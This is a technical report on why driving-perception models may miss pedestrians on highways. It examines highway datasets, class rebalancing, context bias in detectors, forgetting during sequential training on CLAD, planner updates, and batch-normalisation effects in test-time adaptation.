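Suitable test data may already exist. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) presents 100,000 separate frames from 14 European countries. Each frame comes with the road type, weather, height of the sun and number of pedestrians, and the labels record how much of each object is hidden. Objects that the lidar also detected have a measured distance. The paper breaks down its results by class and distance, but not by road type.

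### Highway evidence from 2025 and 2026

The detectors in the 2018 and 2019 studies were simple by current standards, and each used a single type of sensor, so their results are a poor guide to the size of any gap in a modern robotaxi. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published pedestrian or cyclist recall separately for highways and city streets, though several come close.

*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,828 short sequences recorded from a heavy truck in eight US states. Of these, 3,244 show highways, 351 show roads outside towns and 233 show urban roads. The best camera detector tested scored 63.9 at up to 50 metres, 43.2 at 150 to 250 metres and 15.3 beyond 250 metres. All the detectors were trained on TruckDrive itself, so unfamiliar roads did not cause the drop. A fully loaded truck at 120 km/h needs 150 to 200 metres or more to stop, so the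 long-range scores matter for the safety of anyone standing on the road.

The scores are broken down by distance, not by class or road type. Separating them by road type would be complicated because, as Ghilotti and colleagues explain in the supplement, a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, assigned the road type from a single image per sequence. If a truck left the highway during a sequence, the whole sequence would still have only one label. Their "Person" class also includes animals, riders and people directing traffic, so a score for that class would not measure pedestrian detection alone.

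Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, tested camera, lidar and combined detectors at a highway construction site. They drove 32 kilometres through and around it and labelled 227,399 boxes, of which 1,424 (0.6%) were pedestrians. Only 39 of the pedestrian boxes came from the night drive, so the team left pedestrians out of the night-time scores.

Even the daytime data reveal little about pedestrians on highways in general. The daytime boxes belong to 53 tracks, each following one person through consecutive frames, and only about a tenth of the recordings were in the test set. If the pedestrians were spread evenly across the recordings, a daytime pedestrian score would depend on about five people. The dataset also has no matching city recordings, so it cannot show whether detectors miss more pedestrians on highways than in cities.

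Osterburg, Albers and colleagues (2025) directly compared urban and highway driving in *HiLO*. They collected about two million frames in western Germany, tuned their methods on one kind of road or on both, and tested them on each. But they studied a step after detection, in which software merges the lists of objects detected by the camera and radar. Their main score also pools all classes, so good results for cars could hide poor ones for pedestrians.

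In a broader study, *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of detector on four datasets and tested each model on all four without further training. On Cityscapes, the detector trained on BDD100K scored 27.5, compared with 40.2 for the one trained on Cityscapes. The loss was far greater in the other direction. On BDD100K, the Cityscapes detector scored 2.5, compared with 29.8 for the one trained on BDD100K.

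These figures follow the headings of the paper's table, although its text swaps the two directions. The headings are more plausible, because the paper also reports that the Cityscapes detector failed on night-time and glare images, and attributes this to a lack of variety in its training data. Different names for the same object cannot explain much of the loss, because the score of 2.5 rose only to 4.0 when the team gave credit for labels with a similar meaning. Cityscapes has about six times as many people per image as BDD100K, but the two datasets also differ in country, camera, weather and light. The study gives no separate scores for pedestrians, so it cannot show whether the difference in the number of people contributed to the loss.

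### Rebalancing the classes in nuScenes

If a detector does badly on a class because it has seen few examples, engineers can try to give that class more influence in training. Katare, Solans Noguero and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes*, using nuScenes, a dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. Adult pedestrians make up 21.6% of the labels in nuScenes, so they are not a minority class. Bicycles make up 2.5%, motorcycles 2.4%, construction workers 2.0% and children 0.3%.

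Before rebalancing, a small image-recognition network had an average precision of 86.3 for pedestrians, 77.8 for motorcyclists and 54.7 for cyclists in normal conditions. At night, its average precision fell to 78.1 for pedestrians, 38.3 for motorcyclists and 7.5 for cyclists. Rarity cannot fully explain these differences, because cyclists and motorcyclists are almost equally common in nuScenes, yet their scores differ by 23 points even in normal conditions. A bicycle's thin frame may be harder to make out, especially in the dark.

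Katare and colleagues combined several remedies. They duplicated examples of rare classes, removed some of the common ones, and added rotated and flipped images. They also weighted each error by the inverse of the class's share:

w(y) = 1 / P(y)

where P(y) is the share of class y among the labels. This gives about 4.6 for pedestrians and 40.7 for cyclists, so an error on a cyclist counts about nine times as much. The team then scaled the weights to keep training stable.

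The gains were modest. The overlap between the model's output and the true object, averaged over the three classes, rose from 71.3% to 75.6% for ResNet18, an older type of image network, and from 74.9% to 79.2% for a vision transformer, a newer type. The nuScenes detection score, which combines several measures of accuracy, rose by about 3 points for each. These averages do not show how much of the improvement came from cyclists, or whether accuracy for pedestrians fell. The team also found that giving the classes equal numbers of examples did not make the models respond to them equally.

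Rebalancing cannot replace collecting more data, because duplicating a cyclist's image does not add any new cyclists to the training set. Weights based on a whole dataset also do not vary with the type of road. In nuScenes, pedestrians get the smallest weight of the three classes because they are common overall. If engineers added highway images and used the same formula, the few pedestrians on highways would get that small weight too. Giving them a larger one would require a separate weight for each combination of class and road type, and even that would not help much with as few examples as the seven highway pedestrians in the SODA10M training images.

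## How far recognition depends on an object's usual surroundings

Rebalancing changes how much pedestrians influence training, but not the surroundings they appear in. If nearly all of them appear beside pavements and shop fronts, a detector can learn to treat these surroundings as evidence of a pedestrian. This context shortcut may make it miss a person on a highway shoulder whom it would have detected in a city.

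### How surroundings become evidence

Each layer of an image network combines values from neighbouring positions, so deeper layers draw on larger areas of the image. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) point out in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation* that this mixes an object's features with those of its background. They also suggest that a network learns to recognise road before vehicles, because road is simpler and fills more of the image, although they did not test the order of learning.

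A model can also use the surroundings to set the prior odds in Bayes' rule. If it recognises a highway from the barriers and lane markings, it can start with low odds of a pedestrian, whereas downtown it can start with much higher odds. This is a sound use of evidence if the odds are right, but it becomes a shortcut when the surroundings override a clear view of the object.

Ordinary test sets rarely reveal the problem because they come from the same roads as the training data. If 1% of the pedestrians in a test set are far from any pavement, a detector that finds only 40% of them but 90% of the rest will still find 89.5% overall.

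Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) looked for such a dependence in *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* by grouping test images according to what else was in them. They trained a detector on emergency vehicles and tested it on sets of 43 images each. It detected 34 of 54 vehicles (63%) in the ordinary set, 40 of 48 (83%) in images with buildings and 25 of 45 (56%) in images with people. The difference for buildings is larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference for people is not. The sets contained different photographs, so the vehicles in the images with buildings may have been easier to detect for other reasons.

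### The benefits of context

Surroundings help most when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden. A distant pedestrian may be only a few pixels wide, and the pavement underneath can be better evidence than anything inside the bounding box. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) examined the errors of pedestrian detectors and concluded that finding small pedestrians requires the pixels around the box as well as those inside it. Context can also prevent false alarms. When the detectors mistook background for a pedestrian, it was most often an upright structure, and a wider view would show more of the structure and allow a rough estimate of its height.

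In *Seeing without Looking*, Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar (2019) measured how much context helps on average when a detector classifies each region separately. They added a second network that received only the class, confidence and position of every box in an image and gave each box a new confidence score. This raised average precision by 0.5 to 1 point on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. Part of the gain came from removing duplicate boxes, and part from lowering the scores of objects that did not fit the scene, such as a "sports ball" in a tree.

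The same adjustment could cause the system to miss a real pedestrian in an unusual place. If the training images rarely showed people among trucks and crash barriers, the second network might lower a correctly detected person's score below the threshold. The average would still improve if such cases were rare enough.

### Which things usually appear together

To find out whether current models rely on context too much, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, first had to define which objects are usual companions. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two classes appear in the same image with how often they would do so by chance:

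NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a) and P(b) are the shares of images containing class a and class b, and P(a, b) is the share containing both. The result is 0 if the classes appear independently of each other, 1 if they only ever appear together, and −1 in the limit where they never appear together. In COCO, toasters and microwaves have a high value, toasters and cars have a low one, and toasters and giraffes never appear together.

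The formula can also be applied to a class and a type of road. The values below use the SODA10M training counts given earlier:

| Class | City street | Country road | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | +0.30 | −0.08 | −0.62 |
| Cyclist | +0.18 | +0.25 | −0.52 |
| Car | −0.06 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Truck | −0.24 | −0.18 | +0.30 |

For example, pedestrians make up 10.8% of all objects, and 48.5% of all objects are on city streets. If object type and road type were unrelated, 5.2% of all objects would be pedestrians on city streets. The actual share is 10.2%, nearly twice that, which gives a value of +0.30. Pedestrians on highways are about 150 times rarer than expected by chance.

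These values were calculated for this report and do not appear in either study. The calculation counts objects, whereas Gairola and colleagues count images, so a crowd of 20 people counts 20 times here and once in their method. The NPMI of −0.62 for a pedestrian on a highway is far below the −0.23 average for the unusual pairs in their photographs, but it is based on seven sightings. The SODA10M test images, which have a larger share of highway pedestrians, give about −0.27.

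### Objects in unusual company

Gairola and colleagues ranked the possible partners of each COCO class by NPMI and called the top fifth typical and the bottom fifth atypical. An image of a skateboard, for instance, went into the typical set if it also showed a typical partner and no atypical one, and into the atypical set if it showed an atypical partner and no typical one. This produced 465 typical and 389 atypical images covering 64 classes.

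They then tested models from five families, and all of them did worse on the atypical images. These are the gaps they give for four of the families:

| Model | Task | Score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, large version | Detects a fixed list of classes | Average precision | 5.4 |
| Co-DINO, small version | Detects a fixed list of classes | Average precision | 9.5 |
| Grounding DINO | Detects objects named in text | Average precision | 6.3 |
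| DINOv3 | Names the classes in an image | F1 | 8.6 |
| CLIP | Matches images to text | Mean average precision | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Matches images to text | Mean average precision | 11.0 |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number. Because the scores differ, the table does not show that OpenCLIP depends on context twice as much as Co-DINO. The fifth family, represented by LLaVA-OneVision, is language models that can also process images.

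The gap's existence is better established than its size. Of the 64 classes, 28 had fewer than three atypical images. Gairola and colleagues also tried other definitions of "typical" for the small Co-DINO. With standard training, the gap was 9.2 points between the most and least typical fifths of images, but only 4.9 between the most and least typical tenths. If unusual surroundings were the only cause, the gap should have been wider between the more extreme groups. The typical and atypical sets had similar numbers of images for each class, but the objects in them may still have differed in size or visibility.

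### Generated scenes

Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 generated scenes, to test pairs of objects that nobody has photographed together. A language model planned most of the layouts and wrote a caption for each scene, an image generator rendered the scenes, and other models labelled the objects and rejected scenes with unwanted objects. Each scene contains one main object, either alone or with up to five partners. The partners are typical or atypical for the main object. In a separate group, nearly all of them belong to classes that never appear with the main object in COCO's training images.

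The number of partners had a large effect. A version of DINOv3 trained further on COCO scored 88.6 with four typical partners and 48.0 with four atypical ones, while the small Co-DINO scored 85.5 and 77.3. LLaVA-OneVision had smaller gaps between typical and atypical partners, and they did not grow with the number of partners.

Poor rendering could have caused these failures, so the team asked people to list what they saw in 200 scenes from an early version of the set. The participants named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of those where it appeared with objects never normally found near it. On the same scenes, DINOv3's rate fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The objects were therefore clear enough to recognise, and the model was giving too much weight to the other objects around them.

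Changing only the background had much less effect. With no partners in the scene, an unusual background lowered Co-DINO's score by 2.9 points and left Grounding DINO and the further-trained DINOv3 about as accurate as before. This comparison is the study's closest equivalent to moving a pedestrian from a city street to a highway, so the larger gaps may not apply to roads. But a version of DINOv3 with only its final layer trained on COCO lost 10.8 points from the background alone.

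### Larger models and more training data

More training data did not reduce the dependence on context. OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion images, had a larger gap than CLIP, trained on 400 million, both on photographs (11.0 against 9.5 points) and on STRANGE-Bench (14.7 against 10.8). Across three generations of DINO, the gap on STRANGE-Bench rose from 19.3 to 21.5 and then 23.9 points as the training set grew from ImageNet's roughly one million images to 1.7 billion. The training methods also changed between those generations, so the extra data may not have caused the increase. But more ordinary images would repeat the usual combinations of objects, so there is little reason to expect them to remove the shortcut.

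When the training data stayed the same, the gap was smaller in larger models. It fell from 16.5 points in a small OpenCLIP to 11.0 in a very large one, and from 28.1 to 19.8 across the same sizes of DINOv3. Most of the improvement in OpenCLIP came before the largest size, which suggests that size alone would not close the gap.

### Pasting objects beside unusual partners

Developers can also change the combinations that a model meets in training. A common technique is to cut objects out of some images and paste them into others. Gairola and colleagues modified it so that unusual combinations come up more often. Their method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, takes the largest object in an image as the anchor a and chooses a class j to paste with probability

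P(j | a) ∝ π(j) × exp(β × A(a, j)), with A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

Here π(j) is the same for every class, and β, set to 3.5, controls how strongly the method favours unusual partners. With a highway as the anchor and the SODA10M values above, the method would paste in pedestrians about five times as often as trucks. The full method also adds 7,805 generated scenes in the last part of training.

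The largest gains were for DINOv3:

| Training | Gap on photographs | Gap on STRANGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Ordinary pasting | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Pasting beside unusual partners | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Compared with standard training, the new method reduced the gap by 1.6 points on photographs and 23.0 points on generated scenes. But ordinary pasting already achieved nearly all of this reduction, probably because pasting objects at random puts many of them beside things they rarely appear with. Over four training runs of each method, the average gap on photographs was 4.2 points with ordinary pasting and 4.1 with the new method.

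The extra training scenes came from the same image generator as the test scenes, which could have inflated the results. Gairola and colleagues checked this with classes absent from the extra scenes and with a second version of the generator, and the method kept a small advantage over ordinary pasting. Its benefit for DINOv3 almost disappeared on Objects365, another collection of real photographs. The model scored 32.3 on atypical images there, compared with 32.2 after standard training.

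Erasing the second object from training images that contained two classes was less effective than varying it. This reduced the gap on STRANGE-Bench only from 20.0 to 18.2 points and slightly widened the gap on photographs. Training on isolated objects still gives a model no examples of strange combinations.

Pasting pedestrians into highway training images would weaken the link between pedestrians and pavements, but it would also raise the share of pedestrians among highway objects. A detector might then find more people on highways simply because it had learned that they are more common there, and it might also raise more false alarms.

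### Evidence from driving images

Son and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of German city streets, used an object's surroundings as a shortcut to recognizing it. They set the network's internal features to zero wherever the image showed road and, in a separate test, wherever it showed sky. Removing the road features harmed vehicle detection more than removing the sky features, especially for small vehicles. In a related count, the detector found 76% of cars with the road present and 65% with it removed.

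Context is a plausible explanation, since a distant car covers few pixels and is nearly always on a road. But the road also touches the car's bottom edge, while the sky is usually farther from the car in the image, so suppressing road may have damaged features that help outline the car. In addition, the network was not trained on images with blank patches in their features.

In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, the same group (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025) later pasted whole road users from Cityscapes onto randomly chosen background images. The mean average precision of an ordinary detector fell from 65.4 to 43.1. Part of this large drop may come from the pasting itself, which can leave unnatural edges and lighting.

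Their remedy, mask pooling, keeps object and background features separate when the network condenses an image. It raised the score on the random backgrounds to 59.8, but the network received the true outline of every object during the test, which a car on the road does not have. When the team enlarged the outlines by about 10%, the score on ordinary Cityscapes images fell from 73.6 to 65.6.

Hiding random patches of the training images is more practical because it needs no outlines. In their 2024 study, this weakened the links between objects and backgrounds and raised the detector's score in artificial fog from 51.2 to 53.6. By contrast, they found stronger links in a detector adapted to fog using unlabelled foggy images and a method called ALDI++. They suggest that fog obscures the objects, so the adapted detector gains accuracy by relying more on the background. Adapting a detector to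 new conditions can therefore improve its score while making it more dependent on an object's surroundings.

None of these experiments compares pedestrians on highways with pedestrians in cities. Gairola and colleagues used everyday photographs and pairs of objects, and people are a difficult class for their method because they appear with almost everything in COCO. Even the "small" objects in STRANGE-Bench could cover up to 4% of the image, or a square about 200 pixels wide, far larger than a distant pedestrian. Their models used single images, while a self-driving car may have lidar, radar and successive frames to confirm an object's shape and movement.

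A person can also be in an unusual place among familiar objects, like the woman crossing a road away from a crosswalk in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. NPMI would not capture this because it does not account for position. Gairola and colleagues tested separately whether DINOv3 relied on the usual arrangement of two objects and found no measurable effect. However, they had only 221 scenes, and an earlier version of the test had given a result in the opposite direction.

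A direct test for driving would be to paste the same pedestrians, at the same size and in similar light, into both city and highway images. Artifacts of pasting, such as cut edges, would appear in both sets, so if a detector found fewer of the pedestrians in the highway images, the surroundings would be the likely cause. Repeating the test at different sizes would show whether the drop affected only distant people, for whom some reliance on context is reasonable, or also people in plain view.

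## What a model forgets when it learns in the order of a drive

Training images are usually shuffled, but a model that learned on the road might receive hundreds of cars and trucks in a row. Neural networks trained this way tend to lose accuracy on what they learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. CLAD, a 2022 benchmark by Verwimp and colleagues, tests how well a model learns from SODA10M images in the order they were taken.

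### Three days and nights in sequence

CLAD's classification test uses the 22,249 cropped objects counted earlier. The model is an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. It trains on the labeled road objects in time order, ten at a time, and sees each object once. The stream switches between highway and city often and abruptly, while day turns to night more gradually.

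Each class except car is missing from the stream for some periods. No tricycles appear at night in the training images, so none of the 2,119 objects the model trains on during the last night is a tricycle.

Verwimp and colleagues test the model at each switch between day and night, always on the same images from other days, and average its mean class accuracy over the tests. A model that labelled every object a car would score 16.7. The average reflects more than forgetting, because in the early tests the model also loses points for conditions it has not yet been trained on.

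Plain training scored 36.8. A model could get about the same score by recognising two of the six classes perfectly and the others almost never. Accuracy on each class closely followed that class's share of the stream.

### How a run of trucks erodes the pedestrian class

A typical classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training reduces a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. The slope of this penalty for one object is

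∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where z_k is the score for class k, p_k is its probability, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each update moves the scores against the slope.

Suppose the model gives a truck probabilities of 80% for "truck", 15% for "car" and 5% for "pedestrian". The update raises the truck score with a strength of 0.20 and lowers the car and pedestrian scores with strengths of 0.15 and 0.05. Asadi, Davari and colleagues point to this suppression of absent classes as a cause of heavy interference with earlier learning (*Prototype-Sample Relation Distillation*, 2023).

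The model computes the pedestrian score by multiplying an image's features by a set of weights, and the update subtracts a little of the truck image's features from those weights. An image of a pedestrian at the roadside shares some of these features, such as the road surface or the blur, so its pedestrian score also falls.

A pedestrian in the stream would push the score up. If the model gave her a 5% probability of being a pedestrian, the upward push would be 0.95, 19 times the downward push from the truck. The pushes would cancel out if one object in 20 were a pedestrian. In general, they balance when the average probability for a class equals its share of the training objects. Only about one in 1,400 highway objects in the training stream is a pedestrian, so a long stretch of highway moves the average down towards that figure. The downward pushes shrink as the probability falls, but nothing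 reverses them until pedestrians return.

The layers that extract features can change as well. Verwimp and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to tell lemons from limes by colour and then needs shape when bananas are added. Similarly, when a model trains only on cars and trucks, nothing in that training preserves the features that separate a pedestrian from a cyclist.

### A memory of 1,000 objects

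The usual remedy is replay, in which the model trains on stored examples along with new ones. Verwimp and colleagues allowed a memory of 1,000 objects, divided equally among the six classes. Before each update, they added stored objects to the batch until every class had at least

2b / C

objects, where b is the number of new objects and C the number of classes. With ten new objects and six classes, this comes to 3.3, or four whole objects. If the new objects are six cars and four trucks, the memory supplies four pedestrians, four cyclists, four trams and four tricycles, for a batch of 26. The pedestrian score then gets upward pushes even on a highway.

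This raised the result from 36.8 to 53.5. One weakness is that the model would train on each of the 166 or so tricycles in memory about five times during the last night, which takes 212 batches with four stored tricycles in each.

Verwimp and colleagues also ran a challenge in 2021 that limited model size, batch size and memory. The top three entries scored 68.6, 65.5 and 64.5, and all used some form of replay. *Online Continual Learning via Multiple Deep Metric Learning and Uncertainty-guided Episodic Memory* (Kurniawan, Wei and Gong, 2021) describes the third-placed entry, which chose which objects to store by how uncertain the model was about them.

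The winners later developed their entry further in *Continual Learning in Real-Life Applications* (Graffieti, Borghi and Maltoni, 2022). The new version kept 100 objects per class in a main memory and used the remaining space to collect objects from the current day or night. Each object of a class had an equal chance of ending up in that collection, so a truck that stayed in view for many minutes could not fill it just by coming last. Half of each batch came from the main memory.

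They also protected the final layer, which computes the class scores. After each period of training, they merged its old and new weights according to how many examples of each class the model had been trained on before and during that period. If no pedestrians had appeared then, the layer would keep its old pedestrian weights.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time and tested on CLAD's validation images:

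| Version | Overall accuracy | Mean class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.9 | 70.8 |
| Memory not balanced by class | 88.1 | 66.0 |
| No memory | 81.6 | 56.6 |
| Feature layers frozen | 73.9 | 47.9 |

Removing the memory lowered mean class accuracy by 14 points but overall accuracy by only 8, so accuracy fell more for the rarer classes. Freezing the feature layers would stop them from forgetting, but it lowered accuracy more than removing the memory did, probably because features learned from general photographs are poorly suited to small crops of road users.

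The winning entry's lead over the simple balanced memory did not come only from better replay. Even without a memory, the method scored far above the 36.8 for plain training, although the two scores come from different test images. The team also enlarged the crops to the size used in ImageNet training and found that this improved accuracy.

### Separating order from rarity

A class-balanced memory counters the effect of order by bringing back classes that have disappeared from the stream. It also counters the effect of rarity by giving rare classes a larger share of the training. The rise from 36.8 to 53.5 is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

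To isolate the effect of order, Graffieti and colleagues trained on the stream with no limit on storage, once in time order and once with all the objects shuffled. The overall share of each class was the same in both runs. They estimate that shuffling improved mean class accuracy by about 20%. On a second dataset, of household objects, the gain was about 50%. When the model also went through the shuffled road objects many times, accuracy reached about 80%, even though tricycles were still only 1% of the data.

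Shuffling also mixes day with night and highway with city, so the gain may not come only from breaking up runs of the same class. To isolate the effect of those runs, researchers could keep the original sequence of labels but fill each position with a random object of that class from any hour or road. The class shares would still rise and fall as they did on the drive, but the lighting and surroundings would be mixed.

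A later method on the same data allows the opposite comparison, in which rarity matters but the order of training does not. Zhuang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving*, kept a large image network frozen and trained only a classifier on its features. They calculated the classifier's weights directly instead of adjusting them step by step:

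W = (Σ xᵀx + γI)⁻¹ Σ xᵀy

Here x is an object's features written as a row of numbers, y is a row with a 1 for its class and 0 for the others, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a setting that keeps the weights from becoming too large. Both sums run over all the objects so far. The order of the objects doesn't change the sums, so a pedestrian seen before 10,000 trucks counts as much as one seen after them. The method stores only the running totals, not the images.

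An earlier classifier of this type, ACIL, does not forget but still favours common classes. It scored 55.0. Zhuang and colleagues corrected this bias by recording the average and spread of each class's features and generating artificial examples until every class was as large as the largest. By the end of CLAD's training stream, the 221 real tricycles would need about 10,000 artificial ones. The correction raised the score to 66.3. Both classifiers had trained on the same real objects at every test point, so the 11-point difference measures the effect of correcting for rarity.

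The two effects cannot be added together because they come from different networks. The 66.3 also cannot be compared fairly with the challenge winner's 68.6, because Zhuang and colleagues stored no examples but used a network with 304 million parameters, far above the challenge's limit.

CLAD supplies the correct label for every object, but a car on the road would not have these labels. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) gets them from annotation in the cloud. Combining this annotation with a test for unfamiliar objects improved accuracy on both the original training classes and a new stream of road objects from nuScenes. Other researchers let the model adapt without labels, and *AR-TTA* (2023) tested this on CLAD's stream.

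### City, highway, night and rain in turn

CLAD's second test uses whole images, and the model must find the objects as well as classify them. Training has four stages: city streets on clear days, highways by day, all roads at night, and rainy days. The model can go through each stage several times before moving on, but does not return to earlier ones. The highway stage contains 10,173 objects, of which only 30 are pedestrians, 11 are cyclists and one is a tricycle.

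With plain training, the average of the four final scores was 59.8 mAP. Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Re-examining Distillation for Continual Object Detection*, give the scores after each stage:

| After training on | City | Highway | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 64.2 | | | |
| Highway | 53.5 | 54.3 | | |
| Night | 51.2 | 44.2 | 74.7 | |
| Rain | 53.0 | 50.1 | 61.5 | 74.4 |

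Highway training lowered the city score by 10.7 points. The city training and test images did not change, so the overall rarity of a class cannot explain this drop. The lack of pedestrians on highways may not be the only cause, since cars also appear from different angles there. The paper does not break down this result by class, but if the whole loss fell on pedestrians, cyclists and tricycles, their scores would have dropped by an average of 21 points.

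The scores for city and highway partly recovered after the rain stage. Pedestrians made up 2.3% of objects in that stage, compared with 6.8% at night, so the return of daylight is a more likely reason than the class mix. Accuracy on a class can also recover when the class reappears. In *TiROD* (2024), a detection benchmark recorded by a small robot, cardboard boxes appeared in the first two stages and again in the seventh, when the model regained part of its accuracy on them.

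A separate experiment with everyday photographs suggests that a detector can still locate objects whose class it has forgotten. After training on ten new classes, the part of the detector that proposes possible objects found only 5.8% fewer objects from the old classes, but the part that classifies objects lost nearly all its accuracy on eight of the ten old classes. This was a harsher test than CLAD because objects from the old classes appeared unlabelled in the new training images, which trained the model to treat them as background, whereas the few pedestrians in CLAD's highway images are labelled.

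Distillation, another way to limit forgetting, also trains the new model to reproduce some of the old model's outputs. An established version, Faster-ILOD, kept the final city score at 59.3, but scored only 49.5 on highways right after training on them, compared with 54.3 for plain training. It forgot less but also learned less, and its final average was 55.6. An improved version raised the final average to 59.3, still slightly below plain training.

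The challenge winner scored 74.7. The team combined distillation with a memory of 250 images, but its largest gain came from changing the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. Replacing ResNet101, a convolutional network, with a Swin Transformer raised the score by more than 15 points and cut forgetting from 14.3 to 1.7. A similar change had gained only about 6 points on COCO in ordinary training. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that the transformer's features are more general and so remain useful when the scene changes. The transformer's greater size may also have helped.

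The other top entries gained much less. Acharya and Kanan came second with 61.5 by combining distillation with a memory of the images that had the most pedestrians, cyclists and tricycles. The third-placed team replayed randomly chosen images and scored 59.0, slightly less than plain training. The team also tried keeping the images with the most tricycles, but this made its results worse.

### Repeated updates to driving planners

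Updating a model in stages can also cause problems elsewhere in a self-driving system. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested planners, which compute the car's path from a list of objects. They took "deployed" versions of two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and trained each further on seven groups of driving scenarios, one group at a time. The groups were not in time order, and the study did not test recognition.

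The main tests were closed-loop, meaning that a simulated car followed the planner's output for 20 seconds. In 24 series of updates, no update method produced a final planner measurably better than the deployed one. The table shows two of the larger losses and the result of training on all seven groups shuffled together. Higher scores are better.

| Planner | Parameters updated | Deployed | After seven groups in turn | After shuffled training |
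|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | All | 0.528 | 0.258 | 0.480 |
| Diffusion Planner | Small added modules | 0.823 | 0.318 | 0.822 |

Both runs in each pair used the same groups and the same amount of training, so the difference between them mainly reflects the training order, although the learning-rate schedule also changed. Shuffling recovered most of the lost performance for PlanTF and nearly all of it for Diffusion Planner, but neither planner did better than its deployed version.

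For Diffusion Planner, training on one group, labelled "stationary", caused most of the loss in performance. When that group came last, the final score was 0.318. In the reverse order, with "stationary" first, later training recovered much of the loss and the final score was 0.776. When "stationary" came last, replaying 512 stored examples from each earlier group prevented the collapse, and the planner finished at 0.828. On a larger set of scenarios, however, the planner with replay scored 0.820, below the deployed version's 0.851.

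Li and colleagues also found that a common measure of forgetting can miss a loss, because it compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group. For PlanTF, that difference averaged only −0.007, although the final planners scored 0.135 below the deployed one. Most of the loss had occurred by the time the model had learned each group. CLAD's forgetting figures use a similar starting point, so a team deciding whether to release an update would also need to compare the updated model with the one already in service.

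### Retraining on everything at once

Retraining from scratch on old and new data together avoids forgetting because shuffling spreads each class throughout training. If CLAD's objects were shuffled, about two thirds of batches of ten would contain a pedestrian, and a tricycle would appear about once every ten batches. No long run of trucks could then lower the pedestrian score without pedestrian examples to raise it again.

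Shuffling does not correct for rare classes or for class frequencies that differ between roads, and it protects against forgetting only for data in the training pool. Li and colleagues started their shuffled runs from the deployed planners and used only the seven update groups, so the results do not show what full retraining with all the original data would achieve.

Full retraining takes time and computing power. *Gradient-based Maximally Interfered Retrieval for Domain Incremental 3D Object Detection* (2023) reports that training one lidar detector on Waymo's clear-weather data took eight to nine days on four older graphics processors. The paper also says the industry mostly trains offline because it gives engineers more time to test a model before release.

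Retraining on all the data takes more computation with every update. If a company collects ten equal batches of data and retrains on everything so far after each one, it processes 55 batches in total instead of ten. It must also store all the old images, which can raise privacy concerns. Replay reduces both processing and storage, since CLAD's memory holds only 4.5% of the training objects. *Energy-Efficient Continual Learning for Autonomous Driving* compared methods on CLAD's classification test and found that combining several of them reduced forgetting more than simple replay did. But simple replay was the best choice overall, because the gain in accuracy from combining methods was too small to justify the extra energy.

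## What happened when models adapted during the KITTI drives

Unlike the models trained on CLAD, a model that uses test-time adaptation learns without labels, using only the incoming images and its own output. Researchers developed these methods mainly for appearance shift, such as fog or rain that was absent from the training data. In 2022, Gong and colleagues tested several of them on images from KITTI, a German driving dataset, in the order the car recorded them. The unadapted model misclassified 12.3% of the objects, and two common adaptation methods roughly tripled that error.

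### Normalising by the latest batch

Inside an image network, each channel measures some feature of the image, such as vertical edges. A batch-normalisation layer puts the channels on a common scale:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), then x′ = γx̂ + β

Here x is the channel's raw value, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β in training. A frozen model uses the μ and σ² from its training images.

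The first step of most adaptation methods replaces those stored means and variances with ones computed from the latest batch. If fog lowers every reading in a channel by 3, the batch mean also falls by 3, and subtracting it removes the effect of the fog. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) reports that batches larger than about 100 images bring little further gain on CIFAR10-C, a collection of small everyday photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. It also warns that, with this method, the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch.

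For example, suppose a channel has a value of 0 for cars and 2 for pedestrians, and the later layers treat a normalised value above zero as evidence of a pedestrian. A batch of 32 cars and 32 pedestrians has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalisation gives the cars a value of −1 and the pedestrians +1, so the later layers distinguish them correctly.

On a highway, the next batch may contain 64 cars, whose readings vary around 0 with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.1. The layer subtracts a mean of about 0 and divides by 0.1, which stretches this noise to the full range that used to separate cars from pedestrians. About half the cars now land above zero, on the pedestrian side, although no raw reading was near 2.

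Normalisation has in effect moved the boundary between the classes to the batch mean. One pedestrian among 63 cars moves the mean only to 0.03. Her normalised value is about +7, which clearly marks her as a pedestrian, but 38% of the cars still fall on the pedestrian side of the boundary, so the errors in this example are in the common class.

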